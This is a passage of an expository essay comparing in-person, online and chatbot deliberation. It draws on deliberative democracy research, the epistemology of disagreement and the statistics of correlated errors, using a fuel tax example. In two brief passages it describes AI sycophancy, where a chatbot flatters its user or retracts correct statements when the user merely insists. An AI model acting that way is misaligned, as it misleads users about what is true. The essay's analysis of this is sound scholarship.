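# Face-to-Face, Online and AI-Mediated Deliberation: What Each Does for Reasoning, Trust and Tolerance

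## What is being compared

Deliberation is discussion in which people give and weigh reasons about a matter they must settle together. Democratic theorists have long held that deliberating in the same room helps citizens who disagree to reason better and to trust and tolerate one another more. Since the 1980s researchers have also studied deliberation by text chat, telephone and video call, and more recently with AI as the moderator or the other party. Whether people lose anything by deliberating in these other ways is mostly an empirical question, and answering it takes some care because the settings differ in much more than the means of communication.

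Suppose a government is considering raising fuel tax. Twelve strangers, some of whom drive for a living and some of whom own no car, spend a Saturday in a town hall discussing it with a moderator. Another twelve do the same from home on a video call. A further twelve each spend an hour typing to a chatbot that argues the side they oppose. Everyone then fills in the same questionnaire. If the town hall group knows more about fuel tax and thinks better of their opponents than the others do, the reason may be that they met in person, but it may also be the moderator, the longer hours, or the fact that only people who already cared would give up a Saturday.

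### Deliberative democracy and its forums

Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, define deliberative democracy as any practice of democracy that gives deliberation a central place. They contrast it with aggregative democracy, which rests on counting votes, though most democracies combine the two, with people arguing before they vote. Arguing helps people understand the issue, their own interests and other people's, and it clarifies what the vote is about where they still disagree.

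The ideal of deliberation has included mutual respect and the absence of coercion from the start. Early theorists, Jürgen Habermas above all, also wanted participants to exchange reasons and aim at consensus. Later theorists accept personal stories, testimony and humour as well, partly because people with less formal education may find these easier to use. These theorists also accept that a clearer view of a conflict can be a good result. People who talk as they would in a seminar therefore score higher on a scale built on the older ideal.

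Researchers mostly study deliberation in mini-publics, which are groups of citizens, usually chosen by lottery, who learn about an issue and deliberate on it. Grönlund and Setälä describe several formats in *Deliberative mini-publics*. A citizens' jury has 12 to 26 members, sits for two to five days and writes recommendations. A citizens' assembly has 50 to 160 members, meets for 20 to 30 days over many weekends, and votes on what to recommend. Nearly all formats include balanced briefing material, a chance to question experts, and small-group discussion with a trained moderator who upholds rules such as listening and justifying one's views.

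The Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin proposed in 1988, is the most important format for comparing modes. Organisers survey a random sample of the population on an issue, send them briefing materials and invite them to one place for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups and work out questions for competing experts and politicians to answer. At the end, the participants answer the original survey questions again. The group takes no collective decision, because the designers worry about group pressure. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have held more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. In a 2009 poll of citizens from all 27 countries then in the European Union, the share who wanted to do everything possible against climate change, even at the economy's expense, rose from 49 to 61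 percent.

A Deliberative Poll combines reading, expert answers, talk with strangers and a weekend away from home, so a change over the whole weekend doesn't show which part caused it. To isolate the effect of the talk, researchers need a comparison with individual deliberation, in which a person weighs the reasons alone.

### From the same room to a chatbot

A discussion is face-to-face, or in person, when all the participants are physically in the same place. In mediated exchange, people communicate through a technical channel, including video calls, voice calls, live text chat and posted messages. In AI-mediated exchange, the parties are still human, but an AI system moderates, rewrites, summarises or drafts. An AI interlocutor is an AI system that people converse with directly.

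*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how a medium affects people's ability to establish that they have understood each other. In conversation, a speaker needs evidence that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, which the listener gives with a nod, an "uh huh" or a fitting reply. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding, and they list eight properties of a medium that make it easier or harder. Face-to-face talk has six: the two people share a place, see each other, hear each other, receive words as the other produces them, can send and receive at once, and keep their turns in order. Of these, a video link lacks only the shared place. In live typing, in the form they describe, people still receive words as they are produced and keep their turns in order, but they cannot see or hear each other, so even a well-timed "okay" becomes awkward.

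Unlike speech, text also lets people reread messages and, in email, revise their own privately before sending them. A person who needs time to put an argument together may do better in writing than in a hall, where a long pause looks like having nothing to say.

Typing to a chatbot and typing to a stranger are much alike in these eight properties. They differ in whether there is a person at the other end, which the list leaves out because Clark and Brennan assumed there was. Here "in person" has to cover a wider set of features, six of which are in the table.

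| Mode | Bodies in one place | Live timing | Identifiable to others | Human moderator | Human partner | Effort of attending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall with moderator | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | high: travel and fixed hours |
| Video call | no | yes | usually | optional | yes | medium: fixed hours |
| Live text chat | no | nearly | optional | optional | yes | medium: fixed hours |
| Posted messages | no | no | optional | optional | yes | low |
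| AI-mediated exchange | depends on channel | depends on channel | depends on channel | AI may take over the role | yes, though AI may alter the words | depends on channel |
| AI interlocutor | no | yes | no other participant | no | no | low: any hour |
| Individual deliberation | no | no | no other participant | no | no | low |

Several of these cells are design choices, not requirements of the technology. Davies and Chandler (2011), in *Online Deliberation Design*, treat place, timing, moderation and identifiability as separate decisions. Participants in a hall can use laptops, and an online forum can require real names. Moderation can be stronger online, because a moderator can delete a comment before anyone else reads it, while a chairperson in a hall cannot do the same to a spoken remark. Grönlund and Setälä also describe automated moderators, algorithms that imitate a human one. In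 2021, organisers used automated moderation for an entire Deliberative Poll on climate and energy with 962 participants.

AI rewriting resembles the older practice of newspaper editors altering readers' letters before printing them, which Davies and Chandler use as an example of a medium transforming a message on its way. The letter still has an author who holds the opinion, but when a user argues with an AI, there is no such person on the other side. In the fuel tax argument, the user's opponent will not pay the tax or vote on it, and is not a fellow citizen whom the user could come to respect or trust.

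Effort is the easiest of the six features to overlook. A participant who has crossed town for a discussion may listen harder because of the effort already invested. Theorists disagree about which of the six features matter and why. A mode effect is a difference in outcome that the channel causes when content and participants stay the same. A difference in outcome between a hall and a video call can be a mode effect if the moderator, the hours and the kind of participant match. Comparing a hall with a chatbot cannot isolate a mode effect, because the partner changes along with the channel. To find out what the human partner contributes, a researcher has to compare the chatbot with a person who types over the same interface.

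### What the studies measure

The claim for meeting in person concerns reasoning, trust and tolerance, and researchers have several measures for each.

Knowledge is the most straightforward part of reasoning. Grönlund and Herne's *Experimental Methods* uses a 2012 experiment on immigration in the Finnish city of Turku to explain how deliberation experiments work. Participants took a fifteen-question quiz at the start of the day. Researchers can repeat such a quiz after the discussion, or compare the scores with those of people who did not deliberate.

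The standard measure of argument quality is the Discourse Quality Index. Coders read a transcript and rate each speech on matters such as respect and justification. A 2009 version, outlined on the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Bachtiger* page, has five levels of justification, from no reason, through a loose link between reason and conclusion, to two complete justifications or one explored in depth. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) note that the index misses, among other things, the substance of the arguments and the speaker's sincerity. A chatbot that gave two complete justifications for every claim would score near the top, regardless of how much its user took in. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that there is no agreed score at which a discussion counts as good.

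Opinion change is the measure that most often makes headlines. Stanford University presents the shifts in a Deliberative Poll as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become informed. The shift alone is not enough to support that reading. People may change their opinions to fit in with the group. Like-minded people who talk without rules or a moderator often become more extreme in the direction they already leaned, an effect called group polarization. The briefing papers may change opinions without any conversation, and Davies and Chandler think the experiments suggest this. People whose first answers were unusually high or low also tend to give more ordinary ones the second time, even if nothing happened in between. Conversely, a participant may think hard about fuel tax, understand the other side for the first time, and keep the same opinion.

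Researchers look for considered opinion change, a shift that comes from learning and weighing reasons. One check is whether the people who learned most are also the ones whose opinions changed. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) built a Deliberative Reason Index that does not depend on opinions moving in a particular direction. Each participant sorts some 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", then ranks a handful of policy options. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate how closely the two agree on the statements, as a correlation, and how closely they agree on the options. If the group reasons well together, the two numbers should match.

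Two members of the fuel tax group might both worry about pollution and think rural drivers have no alternative, and their views on the statements might correlate at 0.8. If their rankings of the tax options correlate at −0.5, something other than the considerations they share is driving at least one of the rankings, and the pair lowers the index. Two people who disagree as much about the options as about the statements do not lower it. The index therefore allows lasting disagreement, as later theories of deliberation require. One weakness is that a group that shares a false belief and reasons consistently from it can also score well.

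Algan (2018), in *Trust and social capital*, argues for the OECD's definition of trust, which is the belief that another person or an institution will act as one expects, in a positive way. Trust in other people and trust in institutions are separate quantities. Surveys usually measure trust in people by asking whether one can trust most people or needs to be very careful in dealing with others, wording that appears in the World Economic Forum's *Do you trust other people?* (2016). Because this question is about people in general, someone may come to trust the other participants in a deliberation and still give the same answer. An unchanged result is therefore weak evidence that trust among the participants did not change. Surveys measure trust in institutions with questions about parliament or local councillors.

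Tolerance is the willingness to grant opponents the same rights and hearing as oneself, whatever one feels about them. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of an opposing party's supporters, and researchers often measure it by asking people to rate the other side from cold to warm. Someone can strongly dislike the other side and still defend its right to speak. Many studies of deliberation measure concepts related to tolerance. The ones that Richards, Morrell and colleagues (2022) review in *Psychological Phenomena in Democratic Deliberation* include the ability to take an outside group's perspective and "deliberative reciprocity", the willingness to judge opponents' arguments reasonable and worth considering.

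These measures can move in opposite directions. In a 2007 Deliberative Poll in Sofia, the share of participants who wanted Roma to live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43 to 21 percent, while the share who thought that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease rose from 60 to 69 percent. The same can happen with attitudes toward supporters of an opposing party, so a study that reports only warmth has not measured tolerance.

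### Random assignment, groups and null results

People who choose to deliberate in person will differ from people who choose to do so online. Random assignment removes that difference on average, but it has to happen late enough that dropout doesn't bring it back. In the Turku experiment, 805 people volunteered, the researchers invited 366, and 207 came, with opponents of immigration especially likely to stay away at the last step. If people drop out of an in-person meeting in this way but not out of a video call, the two groups no longer match. Grönlund and Herne therefore recommend randomising, where possible, only among those who have turned up. In a comparison of in-person and online deliberation, this means that online participants must also travel to the venue and log in from a separate room. The effort of attending is then the same for both groups, so the study can't show what effect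 it has.

A control group matters as much as the lottery, and what its members do determines which effect the study measures. Comparing participants with people who only fill in surveys measures the effect of the whole event, while comparing them with people who write down their thoughts alone measures what talking adds. If a study compares two modes without a control group, equal results could mean that both worked or that neither did.

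Participants also come in groups, which reduces the information they provide. The 207 people in Turku sat in 26 small groups. One domineering speaker, or one very good explanation, can affect everyone at the table, so the outcomes of people in the same group are not independent. The usual correction divides the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a group and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. With groups of eight and an illustrative ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.7, and 207 people provide about as much information as 122 independent ones. An analysis that ignores the groups will understate the uncertainty in its results.

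The most common finding in comparisons of modes is "no significant difference", which means that the data do not rule out a true difference of zero. They may not rule out a large one either. Suppose twelve groups of eight meet in halls and twelve more on video calls, and everyone takes a fifteen-question quiz on which scores have a standard deviation of three questions. The hall participants score 0.15 of a question higher on average. With the same ρ of 0.1, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one question in favour of video to about one and a quarter in favour of the halls. If a day of deliberation normally raises scores by a question and a half, the result is compatible with people learning far more in the halls than on video, and with the reverse.

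To show that two modes are equally good, researchers have to say beforehand how small a gap they would consider unimportant, and then show that the whole interval lies inside that margin. For a margin of half a question in this example, they would need about 470 people, or nearly sixty groups, in each mode, even if the two averages were identical. Grönlund and Setälä write that opinion change and knowledge gains are "largely similar" in person and online, but the strength of that finding depends on the width of the intervals behind it. It is also a mistake to conclude that the hall works better because the hall groups beat the controls by a significant margin and the screen groups did not. The two gains may be almost the same size, one just above the threshold and the other just below, so researchers need to test hall against screen directly.

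## What people can learn from those who disagree with them

Philosophers and psychologists give different accounts of the epistemic value of talking to someone who disagrees. Epistemic value is what a practice contributes to true, well-supported or well-understood beliefs, whether or not anyone finds the practice fair or pleasant. On some accounts the other party has to be human, and on others good arguments are enough.

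### Mill's argument for having opponents

The usual starting point is the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill is arguing against censorship there, but he spends much of the chapter explaining why people need opponents. He thinks people get a great deal wrong but can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. Experience alone isn't enough, because people need discussion to work out what it means. He concludes that a person can rely on an opinion about a disputed matter only after hearing what others say against it.

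An opponent may be right, and refusing to listen then means staying wrong. More often, Mill thinks, each side has part of the truth and needs the other for the rest. Even an opponent who is entirely wrong is useful, because a true belief that nobody contests becomes a "dead dogma", which people repeat without knowing the reasons for it and eventually without quite knowing what it means. Mill exempts mathematics, where all the arguments are on one side. In politics and morals, he reckons that three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of explaining away whatever seems to favour a different one. On that estimate, someone who supports a higher fuel tax but has never considered people who live ten miles from a bus stop is missing most of the case for the tax, even if the tax is a good idea.

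Mill argues that people have to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, "who defend them in earnest, and do their very utmost for them", and not only from their own teachers, who present the arguments together with the refutations. He requires that the arguments come in their best form, that the speaker sincerely believes them, and that the speaker makes a full effort to win. Mill had little reason to separate these conditions because a committed human opponent often meets all three, but an AI interlocutor can meet some without meeting the others.

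An AI system can supply the best form of an argument, since that depends on the argument itself. A current chatbot can probably set out the case against a fuel tax more clearly than most of the tax's opponents could. An AI system can also argue with full effort, but sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter its user, can make it give way at the first objection. Designers can try to prevent this. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype AI opponent that argues from a position written out beforehand so that it does not drift towards the user's.

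An AI system arguing on request does not meet the condition of sincere belief. Whether or not such systems have beliefs, a chatbot that attacks the fuel tax when asked would defend it a minute later if asked to do that instead. How much is lost depends on why sincerity matters. It may matter because believers know the strongest arguments for their side and don't deliberately present them weakly. In that case, an AI that meets the other two conditions doesn't need to be sincere. But a believer also shows that a sane and decent person finds the arguments convincing, which the arguments alone can't show. A haulier who opposes the tax can describe what it would do to her business and answer questions about it, whereas an AI can only report that there are people like her.

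Mill's text mostly supports the idea that sincerity guarantees quality. Where an important truth has no opponents, he tells people to imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. He wants teachers to find "some contrivance" that would make the difficulties as vivid as if an opponent eager to convert the learner were pressing them, and he gives Plato's Socratic dialogues as an example. He also allows that people can go through the whole controversy in their own heads, though with much more labour. A chatbot looks a lot like the contrivance Mill wanted, but he recommends contrivances for questions that nobody disputes any more. He says that people should be thankful for real opponents where they exist, and opponents of fuel tax are easy to find.

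Real opponents also have the practical advantage of being harder to avoid. Mill complains in passing that people who learn only from teachers or books are "under no compulsion to hear both sides". The same is true of chatbot users, who decide when to start and can close the window when the argument becomes uncomfortable. The people in the town hall can't easily leave when the haulier stands up to speak.

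Mill expected the opponents themselves to benefit less. He admits that free discussion often makes partisans worse, because they reject a truth more violently when it comes from the other side. The benefit goes to the "calmer and more disinterested bystander" who listens to them. This makes it harder to cite Mill in support of putting two committed opponents in a room together. His argument fits mini-publics better, since a lottery should select more bystanders than partisans on most issues.

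### How far to move towards someone who disagrees

Mill focuses on opponents' arguments. Philosophers have more recently debated whether the mere fact that somebody disagrees should change one's mind. The hard case is peer disagreement, where the other person is as well informed and competent on the question as oneself.

Suppose Anna and Ben, two members of the fuel tax group, have read the same studies and have equally good records of judging such questions. They disagree about whether the tax would cut car traffic by at least 5 percent within three years. Anna's credence, or degree of confidence from 0 to 1, is 0.8, and Ben's is 0.3. On the equal-weight view, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own, so both should move to (0.8 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.55 and consider the cut only slightly more likely than not.

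The philosopher Adam Elga defends this view with an argument that Kelly (2011) quotes and disputes in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. Suppose that whenever Anna and Ben disagree, Anna could reasonably be 70 percent confident that Ben is the one who is wrong. After a hundred disagreements, without checking any answers, she would have to conclude that she had been right in about seventy of them and was much the better judge. That is absurd, because the disagreements alone give her no information about who is better.

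Christensen (2007) argues in *Epistemology of Disagreement* that rational people allow for the fact that people often respond badly to the evidence they have. In his best-known example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. He argues that neither should be confident in their own answer until they have checked.

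Thomas Kelly agrees that Anna should move some way toward Ben's credence, but rejects meeting at the midpoint as a general rule. After they compare notes, their evidence includes the studies as well as the credences they reached, 0.8 for Anna and 0.3 for Ben. Averaging uses only the two credences and ignores the studies, although both people have read them. If the studies support a credence of about 0.3, then Ben read them well and Anna didn't, and Kelly finds it implausible that both should move equally far. Ben should rise a little above 0.3, because a competent person's disagreement is some evidence that he made a mistake, but he should stop short of the midpoint, 0.55.

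Kelly calls this the total evidence view. He defends it with an example in which two people misread evidence that supports a credence of 0.3, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They meet and settle on the average, 0.8. The equal-weight view counts that credence as reasonable for them, although neither has judged the evidence well.

Anna may be unable to follow Kelly's advice, because the studies seem to her to support 0.8 and she can't tell whether she is the one who misread them. Kelly answers that people who reason well can usually recognize that they have, even though they can't be certain. A mathematician with a valid proof should become less sure of it when a colleague calls it unsound, but she still has the proof.

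*A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* replies to Kelly by defending a view close to equal weight. Elga now makes an exception to the advice to move towards one's critics. In *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010), he accepts that this advice becomes incoherent when the critics dispute the advice itself, so he exempts disagreements about how to respond to disagreement.

Averaging also has a mathematical problem. *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* argues that a fixed policy of taking a weighted average of two people's credences, together with three other plausible constraints, contradicts the laws of probability. For the fuel tax group, averaging makes sense at most when people share their evidence. If Anna and Ben had both started at 0.5 and then read separate, independent studies, they should combine the evidence by multiplying their odds. Anna's 0.8 is odds of 4 to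 1 and Ben's 0.3 is odds of 3 to 7, which multiply to 12 to 7, a credence of 0.63. If both had reached 0.8 from separate studies, they should end up at 0.94, more confident than either was before they met.

People who disagree about politics usually have different evidence, because they have led different lives and read different things. Each therefore has reason to find out what the other knows as well as what the other concludes. It is also rarely clear in politics who counts as an epistemic peer, and *Disagreement, Public Reason and Epistemic Abstinence* warns generally against applying the theory of peer disagreement to political disagreements.

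Neither view requires the other party to be human. Kelly compares another person's judgment to litmus paper, which counts as evidence because its colour reliably indicates whether a liquid is an acid. The forecasts of an AI system with a good record of predicting traffic would count as evidence for the same reason. But if Anna tells a chatbot to argue against her, the fact that it opposes her is not evidence that she is wrong, because it would have opposed whatever view she held. She can still learn from its arguments. The same is true of a human devil's advocate.

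### Treating an opponent as a clue

Marušić and White (2023), in *Disagreement and alienation*, object to both sides of this debate. They imagine a woman and a man working out together who stole some jewels. She thinks it was the butler, and he thinks it was the nephew. If he becomes less sure merely because she believes it was the butler, he is treating her as another clue, like the footprints in the garden. But she bases her belief on the footprints and the other evidence, not on the fact that she holds it. Her belief is therefore not a reason they could share, and people who reason together are trying to reach a conclusion for reasons they both accept.

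On this account, a disagreement is a reason to re-examine the evidence together and delay a conclusion, but it is not evidence for either answer. Marušić and White compare this to waiting for a biopsy result. A patient whose earlier skin spots were all harmless has good grounds to think the new one is too, but it still makes sense to wait for the result before concluding anything. The people in the discussion also owe each other answers to their reasons, which Marušić and White call mutual answerability. They think Kelly's story of the mathematician is persuasive only because the colleagues who reject the proof never explain what is wrong with it.

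The economist Robin Hanson challenged Marušić in an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting called *Disagreement and alienation*. He argued that another person's opinion is relevant evidence, and that people have to act on some opinion before they have finished talking. Marušić answered that people may consider such evidence, but that reasoning with someone involves setting it aside.

Hanson's point about timing is hard to avoid when a deliberation ends in a vote on a fixed date. If Anna still disagrees with a well-informed table when the vote comes, it would be odd for her to ignore the disagreement. Marušić and White are more convincing about the hours before the vote. If Anna had spent them collecting and averaging the table's credences, she would have learned nothing about buses, hauliers or traffic.

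They illustrate their position with the example that nobody can resolve a disagreement with a thermometer. A person may become convinced that its readings are accurate, but the thermometer can't persuade them. A chatbot is a less clear case, since it gives reasons, replies to objections and withdraws mistakes when a user points them out. But it may also withdraw correct statements when the user merely insists, in which case reasons have not resolved the disagreement.

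### Ten people or ten answers from one source

Kelly accepts that the opinions of many competent people can outweigh one's own reading of the evidence, provided they reached those opinions separately, because "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation nearly all accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth that their Harvard-trained contemporaries mostly rejected. The number of philosophers on each side would therefore largely reflect how many students each department had taught.

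The variance of an average shows how much the lack of independence costs. Suppose n people each estimate what the fuel tax would cost a typical rural household in a year. Each estimate misses the true figure by some error. The errors have variance σ², which measures how widely they scatter, and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same mistake. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², divided by n²:

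Variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The term in square brackets on the right is the same factor researchers use to correct for people sitting in groups. With ten people and ρ = 0.1, the variance of the average is 0.19σ². With ρ = 0.8 it is 0.82σ², not much better than asking one person. If a single estimate is typically off by £100, the average of ten is typically off by about £44 in the first case and £91 in the second. Asking more people barely helps in the second case because the variance never falls below ρσ², so averaging even a million estimates reduces it no more than averaging 1.25 independent ones would.

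Ten answers from one source are likely to be highly correlated. If Anna asks a chatbot the same question ten times, the wording will vary, but every answer comes from the same model with the same gaps in its training data. This is why it matters to test how similar AI answers are in practice. A haulier, a nurse on night shifts and a retired bus planner are less likely to be wrong in the same direction, so Anna may learn more from ten people than from ten chatbot answers, even if the chatbot has more information than any one of those people.

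She may also learn less from ten people than from ten chatbot answers. The calculation so far gives every estimate the same σ, but with the correlations above, the average of the chatbot answers is more accurate if the chatbot's typical error is less than about 0.48 of a person's (the square root of 0.19/0.82). The correlation between people's errors can also be higher than 0.1. Neighbours who read the same newspaper share its errors, and conversation raises ρ because people influence each other, so organisers who want the benefit of averaging have to collect the estimates before the talk begins.

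The formula leaves out any error that everyone shares on average. If a government leaflet omits the higher price of deliveries and all ten people rely on it, their average will be too low, however closely their estimates agree. The formula also leaves out people's reasons, and one consideration that nobody else had thought of can be more useful than nine further estimates. A chatbot whose ten estimates are nearly identical can still list ten different objections if a user asks. Finally, the formula applies only where there is a true value to estimate, so it can't help decide whether rural drivers ought to bear the cost.

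### Whether reasoning needs company

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber claim that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with others. People gain a lot from what others tell them, but they also risk being misled, so they check what they hear. When listeners won't take a speaker's word for something, the speaker can give them an argument to judge instead. According to this argumentative theory, people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments, looking for support for what they already think and stopping at the first argument that seems good enough. They are more demanding and objective when they evaluate other people's arguments, because accepting a bad one would harm them.

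Confirmation bias, the common habit of looking for support for one's own view, can lead a lone thinker astray. In a group that disagrees, it becomes a useful division of labour, since each person searches hard for one side's arguments and the others check them. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016), participants solved reasoning problems and gave arguments for their answers. The researchers later showed them one of their own arguments as if it came from somebody else. More than half of the participants who didn't notice rejected the argument.

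In *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (2012), Mercier and the political theorist Hélène Landemore use the theory to explain why deliberation works only when people disagree and actually exchange arguments. If everyone already agrees, nobody checks the group's reasoning, and its members pile up reasons for their shared view. Mercier and Landemore explain group polarization this way. Much the same happens when a person thinks alone. On this account, the polarized groups that critics of deliberation point to lack one of the conditions it needs.

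The theory's claim about evaluation has weaker support in politics than in logic puzzles. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) gave people arguments about gun control and affirmative action, and found that participants put more effort into finding flaws in arguments against their own side. Mercier and Sperber reply that these participants were behaving as arguers, preparing counterarguments to defend a position they already held. That may be right, but the same is true of most people who come to discuss something they care about.

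The political theorist Robert Goodin doubts that the conversation matters so much. In *Democratic Deliberation Within* (2000), he points out that much of any conversation takes place in the listener's head. When a haulier says "it's all right for people with a Tube station", the listener has to work out what the remark implies about the haulier's costs and choices. Talk prompts this reflection, but so can a novel, a documentary or a good briefing paper that makes absent people vivid. Conversation is also impractical for large groups. If each of 10,000 townspeople spoke for ten minutes, the meeting would run day and night for over two months. Goodin therefore wants citizens to supplement public discussion by deliberating within themselves, imagining the position of people they will never meet.

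Goodin's proposal is weak where it relies on people's imagination. Someone who has never run a lorry can only imagine a haulier's situation from the facts they already have, and will probably not think of the five-year loan that ties her to a diesel engine. Mercier and Sperber would add that people make little effort to find objections to their own views. Goodin can answer that good materials provide both the facts and the objections. Experiments that compare discussion with solitary thought can partly test this.

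In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), Jürgen Habermas argues that discussion with others is part of what justifies a moral judgment. He holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in a real discussion. He rejects the idea, which he finds in Immanuel Kant and John Rawls, that one person can carry out this test alone by imagining themselves in everyone's position. In his view, each person is the final judge of their own interests, so nobody else can answer for them. But people also describe their interests in terms that others may challenge, so they can't settle the matter privately either.

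The political scientist Michael Neblo, who connects Habermas's theory with empirical research in *Deliberative Democracy between Theory and Practice* (2015), also treats the exchange of reasons as more than a way of improving individual opinions. This view applies much more to whether the tax is fair to rural drivers than to whether it would cut traffic, which depends on what drivers do, regardless of what people have agreed to. Even for fairness, the view is hard to put into practice, since no country can hold a discussion with everyone a tax affects. Habermas's condition refers to what people *could* agree to, so a critic may ask why a good enough simulation of their objections wouldn't do. Habermas would answer that a simulation can predict that the haulier would say no, but she hasn't said it, and she might have changed her mind, or someone else's, during the discussion.

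### Predictions without a human partner

The table shows what each account implies when a person deliberates alone or with an AI interlocutor.

| Account | Deliberating alone | Deliberating with an AI interlocutor |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | works for the few who make the effort | nearly as good as a human opponent if it argues well and hard, minus what a believer shows |
| Equal weight; Kelly | no second judgment to learn from | a second judgment, if the AI gives its own reliable estimate and is not arguing on request |
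| Marušić and White | no shared inquiry | no shared inquiry, unless the AI can hold a view and answer for it |
| Mercier, Sperber and Landemore | more reasons for what the person already thinks, and more confidence | most of the gain, if the AI really opposes the user |
| Goodin | most of the gain, given vivid and balanced materials | about the same as deliberating alone with good materials |
| Habermas and Neblo | an opinion that still has to face the people it affects | a better-prepared opinion that still has to face them |

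The prediction for Mercier, Sperber and Landemore is an inference, because their theory is about how people treat arguments from other people. It could be wrong in either direction. Users who see a chatbot as neutral may check its arguments less carefully than a rival's and accept bad ones, or they may listen to good ones they would have dismissed from a political opponent.

Experiments can distinguish between some of these accounts. Goodin's account and the argumentative theory disagree about whether people who study balanced materials alone do as well as people who argue. If they do, a partner of any kind can add little to their reasoning. If arguing does help, comparing human and AI opponents would test whether sincere believers add anything further, as Mill's remarks suggest. Neither experiment can test Habermas and Neblo's claim about justification. A group that talked to hauliers and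 a group that talked to a chatbot could leave with identical quiz scores and opinions on the fuel tax, but only the first would have justified its opinion to any of the people who will pay.

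## Arguments for and against meeting in the same room

A reason for wanting human opponents in a debate is not by itself a reason for meeting them in person, since a haulier can explain her objections to a fuel tax over a video call. The classic arguments for meeting in person predate video calls and mostly compare conversation with newspapers, ballots or life in a large state. Some of the benefits they describe depend more on people knowing each other, or simply on people talking, than on sharing a room.

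### Neighbours and town meetings

In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey answered the journalist Walter Lippmann, who thought policy was too remote from ordinary lives for the public to help decide it. Dewey agreed that experts should do the research, but he argued that they don't know what people need unless people tell them, since "the man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches". He thought the public mainly lacked community, which more information alone would not supply.

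In the closing pages of *The Public and Its Problems*, Dewey claims that a full community can only exist where people deal with each other face to face. He argues that deep attachments grow out of close contact with a few people, and doubts that anyone can care much about distant peoples without first understanding their neighbours. He also thinks conversation improves thought, because ideas that nobody shares are a soliloquy, which is "broken and imperfect thought", and because people can reply to spoken words while printed ones stay fixed. He concludes that newspapers and reports produce only a half-formed public opinion until people have talked them over locally.

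The argument about thought depends on people speaking and replying to each other, which they can do by telephone. Someone on a call with two other people probably gets more of what Dewey wanted than someone sitting silently in a hall. The argument about attachment requires people to share a place for years, so twelve strangers who spend one Saturday together are not much closer to being neighbours than twelve strangers on a video call.

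In "The Face to Face Society" (1956), Peter Laslett, a historian of political thought, described the kind of community Dewey had in mind. Its members all know each other, and when a problem comes up they meet and talk about it. They know each other as relatives, customers and rivals, so they can leave much of what they mean unsaid. Laslett did not want to bring such societies back. He thought political theory had inherited assumptions from the small cities of ancient Greece that fail in modern states, where most citizens never meet. Even Athens fits his description badly, because its assembly brought together people who did not all know each other. The quorum was 6,000, as the communication scholar William Keith points out in *Collective Interview on the History of Town Meetings* (Bryan, Keith and colleagues, 2019).

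People at a New England town meeting usually know each other. The residents of a small town gather once a year to debate and vote on local taxes and question their officials. The political scientist Frank Bryan and his students attended more than 1,500 of these meetings in Vermont over thirty years and recorded over 230,000 acts of participation, according to the Vermont Research Newsletter. Bryan thinks the meetings force people to be civil, and Watts (2018) says in a radio commentary that the person you oppose at the meeting may pull you out of a snowbank the next day.

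That gives neighbours a reason to behave well which strangers at a mini-public don't have. Bryan's records support the claim about civility less well than his claim that small towns involve more of their citizens, because a count of who came and spoke doesn't show how people felt about their opponents. Someone can be polite to a neighbour whose help they may need and still want to keep that neighbour off the school board.

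### Empathy and trust in small groups

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge makes a stronger claim for meeting in person. For *Beyond Adversary Democracy* (1983), she studied a Vermont town of 350 adults, which she calls Selby, and a city crisis centre whose 41 employees ran it as equals, interviewing more than a hundred people. She distinguishes adversary democracy, which assumes that interests conflict and settles matters by majority vote, from unitary democracy, in which people with a common interest reason together until they agree. She argues that unitary democracy depends on meeting face to face, because seeing and hearing each other encourages people to empathise and adopt one another's interests, and helps them notice subtle signs of interests they already share.

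Suppose a commuter who favours the fuel tax watches the haulier describe the loan on her lorry, and then starts to want a slower phase-in for hauliers. The commuter's preferences have changed, though the commuter may have learned nothing that a quiz would pick up. Mansbridge calls this "making their good our own" in extracts from the book that the Context Institute reprinted.

Experiments on social dilemmas, in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each person gains by not cooperating, give this some support. Mendelberg (2002), in *The Deliberative Citizen*, reports a meta-analysis of over 100 experiments in which face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 40 to 45 percentage points. The content of the talk seems to matter. When researchers assigned groups of women to discuss either the dilemma or an unrelated subject, only discussion of the dilemma increased cooperation.

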